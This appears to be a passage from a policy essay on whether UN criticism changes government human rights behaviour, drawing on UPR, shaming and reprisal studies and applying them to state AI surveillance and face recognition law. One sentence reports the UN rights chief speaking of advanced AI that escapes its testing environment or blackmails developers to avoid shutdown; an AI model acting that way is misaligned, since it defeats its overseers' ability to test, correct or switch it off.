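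A lottery removes the selection problem because governments that torture have the same chance of an early review date as governments that don't. The countries under review in any given year should therefore resemble the others, which provide a comparison for what the reviewed countries would have done without a review. Schmidt checked this and found that the largest difference between the two groups was in population, at less than a tenth of the typical spread between countries.

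The draw had exceptions. Current and incoming Council members had to undergo review during the last year of their term, which fixed the dates of 56 states, among them China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Switzerland and Colombia volunteered to go early, and Haiti moved to the end after its 2010 earthquake. Schmidt argues that the membership rule does little harm, because the Council adopted it after those states had joined, so none could have sought a seat to get a convenient date. But bigger and more powerful states were more likely to hold seats, and for these 56 the comparison depends on statistical adjustment rather than the random draw.

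A review is also milder than condemnation. Diplomats from other countries question the government's delegation for three and a half hours and make about 150 recommendations on average. They draw on documents from the government, from UN bodies, and from campaigners and national human rights institutions. Every country goes through it, so being reviewed carries no stigma in itself. In the month of a review, people in the country search Google for human rights more often, which suggests that some of the attention reaches the public.

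### What governments did in the year of their review

Schmidt studied how governments respond to past abuse, using a new database of amnesties, trials and truth commissions (official inquiries into past violations). Of the 2,272 country-years in the data, about 470, or 20.7 percent, included a review. If reviews made no difference, the expected number of each type of event in those years would be its ordinary rate multiplied by 470.

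| Government action | Years without a review | Years with a review | Expected in 470 review years | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty for political opponents | 2.43% | 4.44% | about 11 | about 21 |
| New trials of officials for abuse | 13.5% | 18.2% | about 63 | about 86 |
| New truth commission | 1.55% | 0.21% | about 7 | 1 |

Worldwide, over 13 years, reviews seem to have led governments to grant about ten extra amnesties to opponents and start a little over twenty extra prosecutions of officials. These effects are modest, although the amnesties meant a great deal to the people freed from prison. Governments were also less likely to grant their own officials amnesty for human rights violations.

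Schmidt explains the pattern by reactivity, an idea from research on how people behave when they know they are being observed. Sociologists have since applied it to organisations, such as law schools that reallocated money to improve their place in a magazine's rankings. When the UN's Millennium Development Goals measured primary school enrolment, governments less accountable to their own public moved resources to primary schools from secondary schools, which the goals did not measure.

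A government facing review frees prisoners and opens trials because it can report these steps in Geneva, and it avoids a truth commission because a commission might uncover evidence its critics could use. In October 2013 Israel's delegation announced during its review that a group of Palestinian prisoners would be released that night, and several states commended the move and asked for more. The review may have influenced the timing, but it was at most one reason among several, since the United States had helped to arrange an earlier release as a confidence-building measure.

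Schmidt's other main example fits less well. After diplomats raised impunity at Pakistan's 2008 review, the country began nine trials of officials in 2010, two years before its next review. Yet in the data as a whole, the changes appear only in the year of the review, not in the three years before or after.

The fall in truth commissions is the result that most suggests concealment, but it rests on very few events. If the 29 country-years with a new commission had fallen at random, the chance of one or none landing in a review year would have been about 1 in 100. That is unlikely but not extraordinary, especially since Schmidt examined several outcomes.

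Governments' motive is uncertain too. In the first two rounds of the UPR, diplomats' comments mentioned a truth commission only six times but used words beginning with "prosecut" 1,373 times. Governments may simply have focused on what diplomats asked about. That would explain why reviews didn't encourage commissions, but not why commissions fell below their usual rate.

Schmidt also reran the draw 10,000 times by computer to see how often luck alone would produce differences this large. The results for amnesties, trials and truth commissions all looked solid when the reruns reshuffled every Council member, but only the amnesty result did when the 56 members kept their real dates. So there is good evidence that reviews get opponents freed, but weaker evidence that they discourage inquiries.

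Reviews had no detectable effect in either direction on abuse itself, including torture and political killing, or on broader measures of respect for human rights and citizens' participation in politics. Schmidt thinks the pressure is too brief to reach the officers who commit the abuse, many of whom work under little supervision. Some abuse isn't a policy, such as when a court backlog leads a country to hold people unlawfully for months.

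These results are hard to reconcile with Hafner-Burton's, which showed slightly more torture after criticism and some gains in political rights. Schmidt's design is much stronger, and the simplest explanation is that some of the rise in torture Hafner-Burton found reflects critics speaking up when things are getting worse. But a government that ignores a routine review might still react badly to a UN condemnation. The lottery shows only that mild scrutiny applied to every country doesn't increase abuse in the short run. It gives no support to the idea that governments swap one physical abuse for another, because no type of abuse increased.

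### How a government might respond to criticism of its AI

None of these researchers measured surveillance, so applying their results to AI is an inference. If governments react to criticism of their AI as they react to the UPR, a censured state might publish an AI ethics policy and appoint an advisory board but keep the system it was criticised for. A ministry can write a policy in time for a diplomat to present it at a meeting in Geneva, where nobody can see whether the police have stopped running protesters' faces through a database.

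The government might also free some of the people its cameras had identified. They would benefit, as amnestied prisoners do, but the cameras could find them again at the next march. The government would probably be slower to commission an independent audit, the closest equivalent to a truth commission for AI. An audit could reveal how many people the police had searched for, how often the software was wrong and which officials had asked for the searches. Campaigners who want to know whether a concession is real could therefore learn more from whether a government lets outsiders inspect a system than from the principles it publishes.

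The capacity explanation applies less well to AI. A president who wants to end torture has to change what thousands of officers do behind closed doors. A national face recognition system usually runs on servers under a contract, so a minister can switch it off or cancel the contract. A government that keeps such a system running after criticism has chosen to, and it can less easily blame subordinates than a government accused of torture can. This argument is weaker where police forces each buy their own subscription to a search tool.

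Researchers could test some of this with little effort, because reviews still follow the order drawn in 2007. They could count the AI policies, advisory boards and independent audits that governments announce, and check whether governments announce more policies but fewer audits in review years. Governments announce AI policies far more often than they create truth commissions, so the results would depend less on a few cases. The United States' failure to attend its review would complicate the count for that country but hardly affect the others.

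### Whether an insincere reform can still bind

The best reply is that a reform adopted for show may last after the government no longer needs it for that purpose. Schmidt draws on a long line of research into how policies become hard to reverse to make this argument. Once a rule is in place, officials have jobs applying it and citizens plan around it. A government that has publicly announced a policy also faces charges of hypocrisy if it drops it. In the spiral model, tactical concessions are likewise a step towards compliance. On this view, a government's motive for first putting a police officer on trial hardly matters, because the second trial will be easier.

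An AI policy could work in the same way, even if the minister who signed it did not mean it. If the policy says that police may use face recognition only with a judge's approval, a defence lawyer can ask to see the approval, and a journalist can ask how many requests judges have refused. An official who dislikes the system can cite the policy when a superior wants a search done quickly.

Schmidt's data can't show whether censured governments make visible changes and hide the rest. They record when governments start trials, grant amnesties or create commissions, but not what happens to them afterwards. New reforms did not continue at a higher rate after the review, which might suggest gamesmanship, but that doesn't show whether the reforms already made lasted. Schmidt concludes that the evidence does not point decisively either way.

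Weak courts are a bigger obstacle. Amnesties for opponents rose most where judges had little power over the government, and Schmidt acknowledges that reforms made to please outsiders in such places are often just for show. New trials were a partial exception because they also increased in countries with the strongest courts, contrary to Schmidt's prediction. In a country with weak courts, a government that broke its own AI policy might still be embarrassed, but nobody could force it to comply.

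The wording of a commitment also matters. An amnesty frees prisoners and a prosecution brings a named officer before a judge, but a promise to use AI "responsibly" gives a court nothing to apply. A court could apply a rule that the police must delete the image of anyone they haven't charged within 30 days, because it sets a duty and a deadline and there is a specific person who can complain.

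## The case that censure is political and can make things worse

Most of the studies described so far count how much criticism a government receives, or compare kinds of critic, but leave out the relationship between critic and target. The political scientist Rochelle Terman thinks this relationship largely decides the outcome. She argues that governments mostly condemn their enemies, who ignore the criticism or become more stubborn, and go easy on their friends, who might have listened.

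### Why governments criticise their enemies

In an essay for Public Seminar, Terman writes that a government may condemn another's abuses to stop them, to please voters who expect it to speak up, or to damage a rival's reputation. The last two goals don't require the target to change, so a government can condemn an enemy for years without changing its behavior and still get what it wanted. Cronin-Furman (2025), in *Beyond the Backlash*, treats the claim that shaming may have little to do with improving human rights as the core of Terman's argument.

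Governments risk more when they criticise a friend. Saudi Arabia threatened the United States with economic retaliation over criticism of the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018. Many Muslim countries have kept quiet about China's treatment of the Uyghurs, and Terman attributes their silence to fear of losing a profitable partnership.

When an enemy condemns a government, its ministers can dismiss the criticism as propaganda, and they have no relationship to protect. Giving in may even hurt them, because opponents at home can accuse them of bowing to the enemy. When an ally complains, it has evidently decided that the matter is worth a quarrel, and ministers risk damaging the relationship if they ignore it. Terman told the University of Chicago that shaming is therefore "most common in situations where it is least likely to be helpful".

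Terman's main example of pressure between partners is modest. According to Aloisi's (2024) review of her 2023 book, *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, she thinks American criticism after Khashoggi's murder led the Saudi government to release some dissidents. She also claims, though nobody can know this, that more reforms would have followed if the Biden administration had kept up the pressure instead of recognising the crown prince's legal immunity.

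### Friends and rivals in the Universal Periodic Review

The largest body of evidence for the theory comes from the recommendations governments make to each other in the UPR. Terman and Voeten (2017), in *The relational politics of shame*, analysed 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions. Governments accepted 96 percent of those that offered praise or asked for almost nothing, 84 percent of vague ones, and 56 percent of those that demanded a change in behaviour.

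Terman and Voeten measured friendship by votes in the UN General Assembly, military alliances, arms sales and aid. Friendly states were more likely to speak at a review and slightly gentler when they did. A reviewer's severity, on a scale from 1 to 3, was 0.13 lower for each standard deviation (the typical spread between countries) by which its UN voting was closer to the target's. At Tunisia's review in 2008, less than three years before Tunisians overthrew their government, more than 50 of the 64 states that spoke congratulated the country on its record. Japan, a donor, called it a model of democracy, and France avoided the subjects of torture and free expression.

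Still, 0.13 is a small difference, and military allies made 1,454 of the most demanding recommendations, or about 9 percent of them. Terman's claim that criticism is rarest where it would help most is true of the UPR only as a tendency, although the contrast may be sharper in less polite forums.

The table shows how several things changed the chance that a government would accept a demanding recommendation, with the others held constant.

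| Feature of the recommendation | Change in chance of acceptance, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Critic's UN voting is one standard deviation closer | +8 |
| Critic sells arms to the target | +6 |
| Subject is women, children or trafficking | +16 |
| Subject is economic and social rights | +11 |
| Subject is migration | −12 |

A government that accepts 56 of 100 demanding recommendations would accept about 64 from a critic whose voting was one standard deviation closer to its own. Formal alliances made no clear difference once Terman and Voeten took voting into account, and their results for aid varied between versions of the test. Terman has said that the critic matters as much as the criticism and perhaps more, but in these data the subject often mattered more than the critic.

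Terman and Voeten stress that accepting a recommendation is different from acting on it. They cite UPR Info's calculation that, two and a half years after the review, governments had at least partly carried out 48 percent of the recommendations they accepted and 19 percent of the rest. Even if acceptance caused the whole 29-point gap, eight extra acceptances per 100 demands would produce only two or three extra reforms. The true figure is probably lower, because governments find it easiest to accept what they already plan to do.

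Friends may also ask for easier things. In *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2021), which also uses UPR data, Terman and Byun found that states tend to press adversaries on sensitive issues that threaten a regime's power and to raise safer topics with friends. Terman and Voeten adjusted for subject, but they used only eight broad categories. Within "speech and political participation", a friend might ask for a new press law and a rival for the release of an opposition leader. Their method would treat the two demands as equivalent, so some of the eight-point advantage may reflect what friends choose to ask for.

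### When defiance wins support at home

Terman's theory also predicts that criticism can make abuse worse, and her best-known case is Uganda. In 2009 Ugandan legislators introduced an anti-homosexuality bill, some versions of which included the death penalty. Western governments condemned it and some suspended aid. In Terman's account, this pressure turned the bill into a symbol of national independence. Parliament passed it unanimously, and President Yoweri Museveni, who by most accounts wanted a milder law, signed it in 2014 in front of the international media.

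Uganda fits only part of Terman's theory, because its critics were its donors and allies, whose criticism should have been effective. In *State shaming often ineffective*, an interview published by Stanford's research centre CISAC, Terman says criticism works best when the target is a strong ally and also accepts the norm, and most Ugandans did not accept that homophobia was wrong. The outcome is also ambiguous. Uganda's constitutional court struck down the law later in 2014 because parliament had lacked a quorum, and Terman thinks Museveni used the court to get rid of it without appearing to give in. If so, foreign pressure did help to remove the law, although Terman believes the dispute had already made homophobia part of Uganda's national identity.

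Critics can do harm by getting their facts wrong. In 2002 campaigners abroad tried to save Amina Lawal, a Nigerian woman sentenced to death by stoning for adultery. Some of the material they circulated was false and stereotyped Nigerian Muslims. Aloisi recounts that Nigerian activists then faced retaliation for working with foreigners and asked the foreigners to stop.

### Shame, anger and national pride

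*Backlash against human rights shaming* (Snyder, 2019) offers a psychological explanation for these reactions. Shame is much harder to put right than guilt, because it concerns what kind of person someone is rather than something they did. People draw some of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to, and psychologists have found that they favour their own group even when its boundaries are trivial. A citizen who had no part in an abuse can therefore feel insulted when foreigners condemn the country for it. Religious and political leaders can turn that anger into a movement, and once the movement has its own institutions, reformers may be worse off than they were before the condemnation.

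Snyder uses "shaming" narrowly, to mean emotional public criticism that humiliates its target, so many of the UN resolutions and reports in the statistical studies would not count. Snyder read Human Rights Watch's ten latest reports in March 2019 and judged that six to eight of them shamed a government in this sense. The organisation's policy is to blame officials and individual abusers, never whole nations. But in all ten cases the abuse reflected attitudes that many citizens shared, so those citizens might have felt accused too. The sample is small, and it does not show how readers react.

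Snyder writes that criticism is least likely to backfire when it concerns specific behaviour that can change, comes from inside the group, leaves popular customs alone and puts pressure on those who help the abuser.

### Experiments on backlash

Survey experiments test the reaction directly by randomly choosing which respondents read the criticism. Terman ran some in the United States. According to another review of *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (Keen, 2025), she found that foreign criticism made Americans less willing to mobilise for human rights. They generally approved of international human rights criticism until their own country was the target.

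Gruffydd-Jones (2018), in *Citizens and Condemnation*, ran a similar experiment with 1,200 Chinese internet users in February 2016. One group read criticism of women's rights in China from an American spokeswoman, another read the same words from an African Union spokeswoman, and a control group read nothing. The American criticism reduced respondents' dissatisfaction with women's rights by about 6.6 percentage points and their willingness to sign a petition for improvements by about 7.7 points. The African Union's criticism had no effect.

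The American effect disappeared once respondents read that the spokeswoman blamed the government and not the Chinese people. This may not be a reliable lesson for diplomats, because everyone who had read the criticism also read this addition at the end of the survey, and their first reaction may have worn off by then. Research ethics also limited Gruffydd-Jones to women's rights, which Chinese media discuss fairly freely. People might react differently to criticism of torture or police surveillance.

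Chinese officials seem to expect some foreign criticism to help them. Gruffydd-Jones collected 1,337 instances of foreign pressure over human rights in China between 1979 and 2011, and found that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had reported 228 of them. American criticism was more than twice as likely to appear there as criticism from other Western countries, after adjusting for how prominent it was abroad. In the four weeks after a diplomatic or military incident between China and the United States, the paper printed about five times as much American criticism as usual.

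Editors were far less interested in criticism that could embarrass the party without stirring up rivalry. When Turkish ministers called the 2009 crackdown in Urumqi "genocide", Chinese state media did not report it. Criticism that revealed specific facts, such as who had been tortured, appeared in only 0.4 percent of cases.

Outside an experiment, people choose what they read. In *Who Reads Criticism Matters* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2026), 1,163 Chinese internet users first picked which of three stories they would most like to read: American criticism of China's response to COVID-19, a report on vaccinations for foreign students, or an article about monster films. About a third picked the criticism, and they were less nationalist than the rest. The study then randomly assigned each person to read either the criticism or the film article, regardless of their choice.

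Criticism had almost no effect on people who had wanted to read it. Among those who had not, it raised satisfaction with the central government by 3 percentage points and with local government by 4.8. But it did not improve their opinion of how officials had handled COVID-19, and it made them 5 to 6 points more willing to support an independent inquiry.

The two projects together suggest that backlash in China depends heavily on whether officials censor criticism or publicize it. Mainly curious people find censored criticism, and their views barely change, while front-page coverage reaches nationalists who would otherwise have skipped it.

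Experiments elsewhere have had conflicting results. Gruffydd-Jones cites studies by Ausderan, by Koliev, Page and Tallberg, and by Tingley and Tomz, in which learning of international criticism made people more likely to disapprove of their government's behaviour. Other researchers found the opposite, including in Israel, where foreign criticism made people less supportive of efforts to improve Palestinians' human rights. Backlash is therefore not automatic, and the critic's identity and the strength of national feeling may explain some of the difference between the results.

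### From public anger to government policy

Survey experiments measure what people say, and governments can act differently. Terman told CISAC that she suspects defiance starts with the public, which rewards leaders for standing firm, but said she had no clear answer. In 2015 Chinese police arrested several feminist activists and held them for a month, which drew protests from governments and campaigners around the world. Gruffydd-Jones thinks international considerations may have helped to win the activists' release on bail. A year later, American criticism of women's rights in China made survey respondents more satisfied with those rights. Foreign pressure may therefore win concessions from officials even when it fails to persuade the public.

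Schmidt found no backlash in actual abuse after UPR reviews, but those are much milder than condemnation by a rival.

Silence can also do harm. Keen agrees with much of Terman's argument but warns, from research in Sri Lanka and Sudan, that friendly engagement easily becomes complicity. In Sri Lanka in 2009, Western governments missed major opportunities to press the government over "safe zones" that were plainly unsafe for Tamil civilians. In Sudan, reluctance to criticise the government did great damage during the famine of the late 1980s, which public exposure eventually helped to end. Keen concedes that Sudan then moved closer to the Middle East and Western governments lost influence there. Terman and Voeten can't say whether silence would have been better in such cases, because they compare critics with one another and have no results for countries that nobody criticised.

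### Reprisals against people who complain

Censure can hurt people even when no rival government is involved. When UN special procedures write to a government about an abuse, the letter normally names the victims and any organisations that spoke for them. The political scientists Christoph Steinert and Hannah Smidt argue that this gives the government a reliable list of determined opponents. Punishing them deters others from complaining and carries little risk, since the UN has little capacity to check what happens to them afterwards. Algeria banned one of its oldest rights groups, the Algerian League for the Defence of Human Rights, for sending the special procedures "false information".

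Steinert and Smidt first compared governments around the world between 2011 and 2022. They estimate that each additional letter raised repression of civil society groups, as rated by country experts, by 6.5 percent of a standard deviation the following year. To address the selection problem, they used staff turnover at the UN as an instrument, because newly appointed experts write fewer letters while they learn the job.

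Turnover is the same for every country in a given year, however, so the method in effect compares about a dozen years. Anything else that changed worldwide in those years could distort the result. The size of the estimate is also hard to believe, since it implies that one letter harms civil society groups about six times as much as the outbreak of an armed conflict.

The researchers also contacted 485 groups that UN letters had named in 15 countries, and 66 replied. In the researchers' preferred analysis, groups' ratings of their relations with the government fell by almost a full standard deviation after the UN named them, but two of the other analyses showed no clear change. With so few replies, the survey adds only a little evidence.

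The Indian evidence is stronger because it tracks reported events. Steinert and Smidt searched newspapers for repression of all 70 Indian groups named in UN letters between 2010 and 2022. Reports of arrests and similar measures became more common after a letter first named a group, and the risk rose by about 47 percent of a standard deviation. Journalists may pay more attention to groups the UN has mentioned, which would exaggerate the rise. The UN might also name groups just as a crackdown on them begins. To check this, the researchers examined month by month the 27 cases in which a letter and repression occurred in the same year, and again found that repression was more likely in the months after the letter.

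None of this contradicts Schoner's finding that treaty body rulings slightly reduce physical abuse, because a government can torture fewer prisoners and still punish the organisation that complained. Steinert and Smidt want the UN to leave names out of its letters by default, but they recognise that it then can't demand a remedy for a particular person.

### What this view predicts for AI

All of this research concerns other abuses, so applying it to AI involves prediction. If Terman is right, American condemnation of Chinese surveillance will change little. The two countries compete over AI, so Chinese officials can present complaints about cameras as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies. According to Aloisi, they answered American accusations over Xinjiang by pointing to the treatment of minorities in the United States and to American imperialism. They could now add the State Department's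 monitoring of visa applicants. If Gruffydd-Jones is right, Chinese newspapers will cover American criticism most when relations are worst. Chinese criticism of American surveillance will probably fail in much the same way.

Criticism among allies is likely to be rarer and more effective. If Britain objected to a Gulf partner's use of spyware, it would put trade and security ties at risk, so the partner would have reason to take the objection seriously. But the UPR results suggest that the gain would be modest and would consist partly of promises. The United States' absence from its own review also removes one of the few routine occasions for its allies to raise the subject.

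Criticism of how governments use AI may provoke less anger than criticism on the subjects Terman studied. Few people see a police database as part of their culture, as many Ugandans saw opposition to homosexuality, so critics can attack it without insulting them. Leaders could still make AI a matter of pride by presenting it as a national achievement. Terman's other condition, that the target accepts the norm, is harder to meet while governments disagree about what they may do with AI.

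Criticism of one named system also gives propagandists less material than a general attack on a country's record, judging by what the *People's Daily* chose to print. But Hendrix and Wong expect criticism to work in autocracies by telling people something new, and censors can keep the public from hearing it. Critics also need to get the technical details right, because officials could use one false claim about what a camera system can do to dismiss the accurate ones, as happened with false claims in the Lawal case.

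Researchers could test the main prediction with an inexpensive survey experiment. They could show people in several countries the same criticism of a city's face recognition system, varying only which government made it, and then ask what they think of the system and of their country's leaders.

People who complain to the UN about surveillance would run the risk that Steinert and Smidt describe, and a government that already monitors phones could also find their associates. Steinert and Smidt left out letters that only object to a law or policy, which don't have to name victims. Those letters are probably the safer way to challenge a face recognition bill, but they can't help someone the police have already arrested.

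## Whether there is an agreed rule on government AI use to enforce

An expert who writes to a government about a face recognition bill has to name the rule that the bill would break. Nearly every state accepts the right to privacy, but that right is so general that a government can usually argue that its cameras comply. Rules on particular systems are more precise, but they either apply only in Europe or are not binding.

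### What the right to privacy requires

Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy. More than 170 states have joined the Covenant. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it, and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Myanmar have not signed it. The treaty therefore doesn't bind several of the governments that campaigners most want to criticise over surveillance.

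OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021) explains how the rule applies to AI. Interference with privacy is unlawful unless a law permits it and specifies in detail when officials may interfere. Even then, it is arbitrary unless it serves a legitimate purpose and is necessary and proportionate to that purpose. Officials must therefore consider whether the AI system can achieve its purpose, how important that purpose is and how much harm the system will cause. If a less invasive method would work equally well, they must use it instead. They must also take into account the surveillance they already carry out, because a new camera network adds to phone interception and existing databases.

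These tests settle some cases. According to OHCHR, a state fails them if it requires phone companies to keep everyone's communications data, or requires welfare claimants to provide biometric data without offering an alternative. A Dutch court banned a system for detecting welfare fraud on privacy grounds. The system combined records on work, housing, benefits and health insurance, and targeted poor and minority neighbourhoods.

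In harder cases, the answer depends on facts that only the government has, such as how many suspects the cameras find and how serious the threat is. The Covenant also allows states to suspend the right to privacy, but never the ban on torture, during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. A minister can admit to surveillance and call it proportionate, but has to deny an accusation of torture. Most research on censure concerns abuses that governments can hardly defend in public, so it may overstate what censure can do about cameras.

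### Where UN experts would draw the line

The High Commissioner's report also recommends that states ban AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law, such as social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens, and systems that sort people into groups on discriminatory grounds. It adds that a computer's prediction should not by itself count as reasonable suspicion, and that systems that are claimed to read emotions from faces lack a solid scientific basis.

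The High Commissioner proposed only a moratorium on remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, usually by their faces. The moratorium would last at least until the authorities could show that their systems met data protection standards and had no significant problems with accuracy or discrimination. But a more accurate system is more dangerous to a dissident, and once the errors are gone, the moratorium depends on the same general privacy tests as before. The report acknowledges that states urgently need more guidance on biometric technology.

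*Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), a report by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, applies the UN's principles on companies and human rights to buying and using AI. When the group's chair, Lyra Jakulevičienė, presented it to the Human Rights Council in June 2025, she told states to set "clear red lines" on AI systems that are fundamentally incompatible with human rights. Her examples, quoted in Biometric Update's *UN cautions govts to safeguard human rights in AI procurement*, were remote real-time facial recognition, mass surveillance and predictive policing.

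A police force with accurate, well-regulated live face recognition might satisfy the High Commissioner but would still cross the Working Group's red line. A government accused of crossing it could reply that UN experts disagree about whether police use of live face recognition is always wrong.

The other two examples are vaguer. "Predictive policing" covers scoring places as well as people, and scoring people threatens a government's opponents far more. "Mass surveillance" has no agreed threshold. According to ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*, the Working Group itself found that the rules on AI are fragmented and lack universal standards with agreed definitions.

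The closest governments have come to a worldwide rule on AI is a resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024. The United States proposed it, and more than 120 other states backed it (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). The resolution calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. It is limited as a basis for censure because it covers only non-military uses. It also names no specific systems, so a critic must prove that a particular use breaks human rights law before the resolution can strengthen the criticism.

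### Europe's binding rules and their exceptions

The European Union's AI Act is much more exact. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, forbids police to use live remote biometric identification in public places except for three purposes:

- searching for missing people or for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
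- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Police need approval from a court or an independent authority before each use. In an emergency they can start without it, but they must request it within 24 hours and, if refused, stop and delete the results. The exceptions apply only in member states that pass a law allowing them, and that law can be stricter than the Act.

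Rules this specific let a critic ask a police force which of the three purposes it had and who approved the search. But the ban covers only live use. If officers film a march and search the footage the next day, the ban doesn't apply, although the Act treats such searches as high-risk and has separate safeguards for them. The rule on predictive policing is also narrow. It forbids scoring people's risk of committing a crime only if the score rests solely on profiling or personality traits, so software that also uses evidence of someone's conduct can fall outside it, as can software that scores places. The Act doesn't apply to systems a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Each member state also decides how far to fine its own public authorities, so a government that breaks the rules may also set the penalty.

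The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has drafted the first binding international treaty on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024, and its signatories include the United States, Canada and Japan. Signing does not oblige a government to follow the treaty unless it also ratifies it. The treaty comes into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. No signatory had done so a year after it opened.

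Even in force, the treaty would give critics little to cite. It bans no particular system and requires each government to consider whether to ban or suspend the uses that it thinks incompatible with human rights, so the government under criticism makes that judgement itself. States don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, provided that those activities respect international law, and the treaty doesn't cover national defence at all.

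### New proposals at the UN in late 2026

On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the current High Commissioner, called for "agreed red lines" on AI. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reported that countries were bringing competing proposals to the Council. Türk (2026), in *HRC63*, was talking about advanced AI that escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, so the phrase offers little to campaigners against police cameras. He addressed the demand to countries that host AI and those in its supply chains, and also called for independent verification.

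Türk separately described government surveillance as an increasingly powerful tool of repression in countries including Angola, Myanmar and Serbia. This was public censure, but he cited no rule in the speech that the three had broken. Angola and Serbia have joined the Covenant, so a critic could have cited Article 17 against them. Myanmar has not, so a critic has to rely on documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is not a treaty.

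At the same session, the Council produced a new resolution on AI and human rights. ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), a set of reactions from civil society organisations, welcomes its provisions on economic and social rights, the environment and the uneven spread of AI. But the organisations regret that the resolution does not sufficiently address AI-enabled surveillance or the freedoms of assembly and association, the subjects on which critics of police face recognition most need clear wording.

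An older series of UN Human Rights Council resolutions, led by South Korea, has the same weakness. According to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Council first adopted its text on new digital technologies in 2019 and has renewed it every two years, most recently with more than 60 co-sponsors. *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025) passed without a vote. The sponsors of one draft in the series include Hungary, whose plan to use face recognition to monitor LGBTQ+ people drew a protest from 17 EU countries. The resolution can't be very demanding if a government with such a plan can sponsor it.

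The Council uses stronger language about journalists. A resolution described in Media Rights Agenda's *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution* condemns "unlawful surveillance" along with killings, torture and censorship, but "unlawful" again raises the question of which law applies. A government whose parliament has legalised face recognition will say that the condemnation does not apply to it.

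Türk also welcomed two new UN bodies, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess research. Its summaries must be policy-relevant but "non-prescriptive", so it might report how often face recognition fails but not tell a state to stop using it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting of governments and other interested parties. South Korea's UN ambassador became one of its co-chairs in October 2026 (The Korea Herald, *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue*, 2026). South Korea, a sponsor of the Council's texts, is therefore in a position to raise human rights there, but neither body can judge a complaint against a government.

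UN members do agree to condemn digital surveillance by governments with few allies. On 18 November 2026, a General Assembly committee voted 95 to 14, with 58 abstentions, for a resolution on North Korea that raised concerns about digital surveillance and technology-enabled repression, according to Prokerala's *UN committee adopts North Korean human rights resolution for 22nd year* (2026). States can condemn North Korea without agreeing on a precise rule about cameras, so the vote is weak evidence of how they would judge an ordinary police force.

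### The case for security and sovereignty

China's main statement on the subject is the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. It calls on countries to respect each other's sovereignty and obey local laws when they supply AI abroad, and it opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. On this view, AI threatens rights mainly when foreigners use it against a state, and police surveillance of a country's own citizens under its own laws is not other countries' concern.

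At the Council, China has mostly avoided open confrontation. When the South Korean resolution came up in July 2023, China and India dissociated themselves from the consensus but did not ask for a vote. eNCA's *UN rights council calls for AI transparency* reports that China's representative objected to "controversial content" without elaborating. China also proposes its own resolutions. In October 2026 the Council adopted China's resolution on accessibility by consensus. China's ambassador, Jia Guide, told members that the resolution calls on countries to put innovation, inclusiveness, fairness and security first in developing digital technology. Global Times' *Human Rights Council adopts China-proposed resolution on accessibility for all* (2026) does not mention surveillance in its account of the resolution.

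The United States now makes a sovereignty argument as well. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In 2026 the country abstained on the North Korea resolution, earlier versions of which it had backed, because the text mentioned the International Criminal Court, which it accuses of infringing national sovereignty. Although the United States led the 2024 resolution on AI, it is therefore less likely to defend a stricter successor.

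The argument against outside limits on how governments use AI for national security has some force. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights obliges governments to protect people's lives, and a police force that knows of a planned bombing is better placed than a committee in Geneva to judge what is necessary. The UN Charter also bars the UN from intervening in essentially domestic matters. And European governments kept national security out of the EU's AI Act, so a Chinese diplomat can fairly ask why other countries should accept outside limits on their own security uses of AI.

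The comparison with Europe is weaker than it looks. The AI Act excludes national security because the EU's treaties leave it to the member states, which still answer to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2021 that court ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications, a national security programme, had violated the right to privacy. A state that chose to join the Covenant also can't call its own commitments foreign interference.

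China made no such promise, but it has domestic rules that critics could use. Its 2021 law on personal information allows face recognition in public places only where public security requires it. The authorities have to put up clear signs and may not use the images for anything else without consent. Critics who cited that law would not need to show that an international norm exists. This fits Snyder's advice that criticism works better when it comes from inside the group. But "public security" is broad enough to cover most of what the police want to do.

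### One city's cameras

Suppose a city installs live face recognition in its metro and main square. A national law lets the police use biometric identification "to protect public order" and gives no further detail. The watch list has 20,000 names, mostly people wanted for crimes but also 3,000 whom courts have fined for unauthorised protests. The cameras scan 500,000 faces a day, and one scan in 10,000 produces a false alert, so the system wrongly flags about 50 people a day. The police keep every face for 30 days and never seek a judge's approval.

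Under the Covenant, the clearest fault is that the law doesn't specify who may go on the list or where the cameras may operate. Britain's Court of Appeal identified a similar fault in 2020, when it applied the European version of the right to privacy to live face recognition in Cardiff. It found that the rules left the police too much discretion over whom to look for and where. But it accepted that the scans had been proportionate, because the benefits could be great and the effect on the man who brought the case was slight.

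The city's search for the 3,000 protesters is the next clearest fault. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation after the Moscow police used face recognition to identify and then arrest a man who had protested alone and peacefully on the metro. But the city could defend searching for the people wanted for murder.

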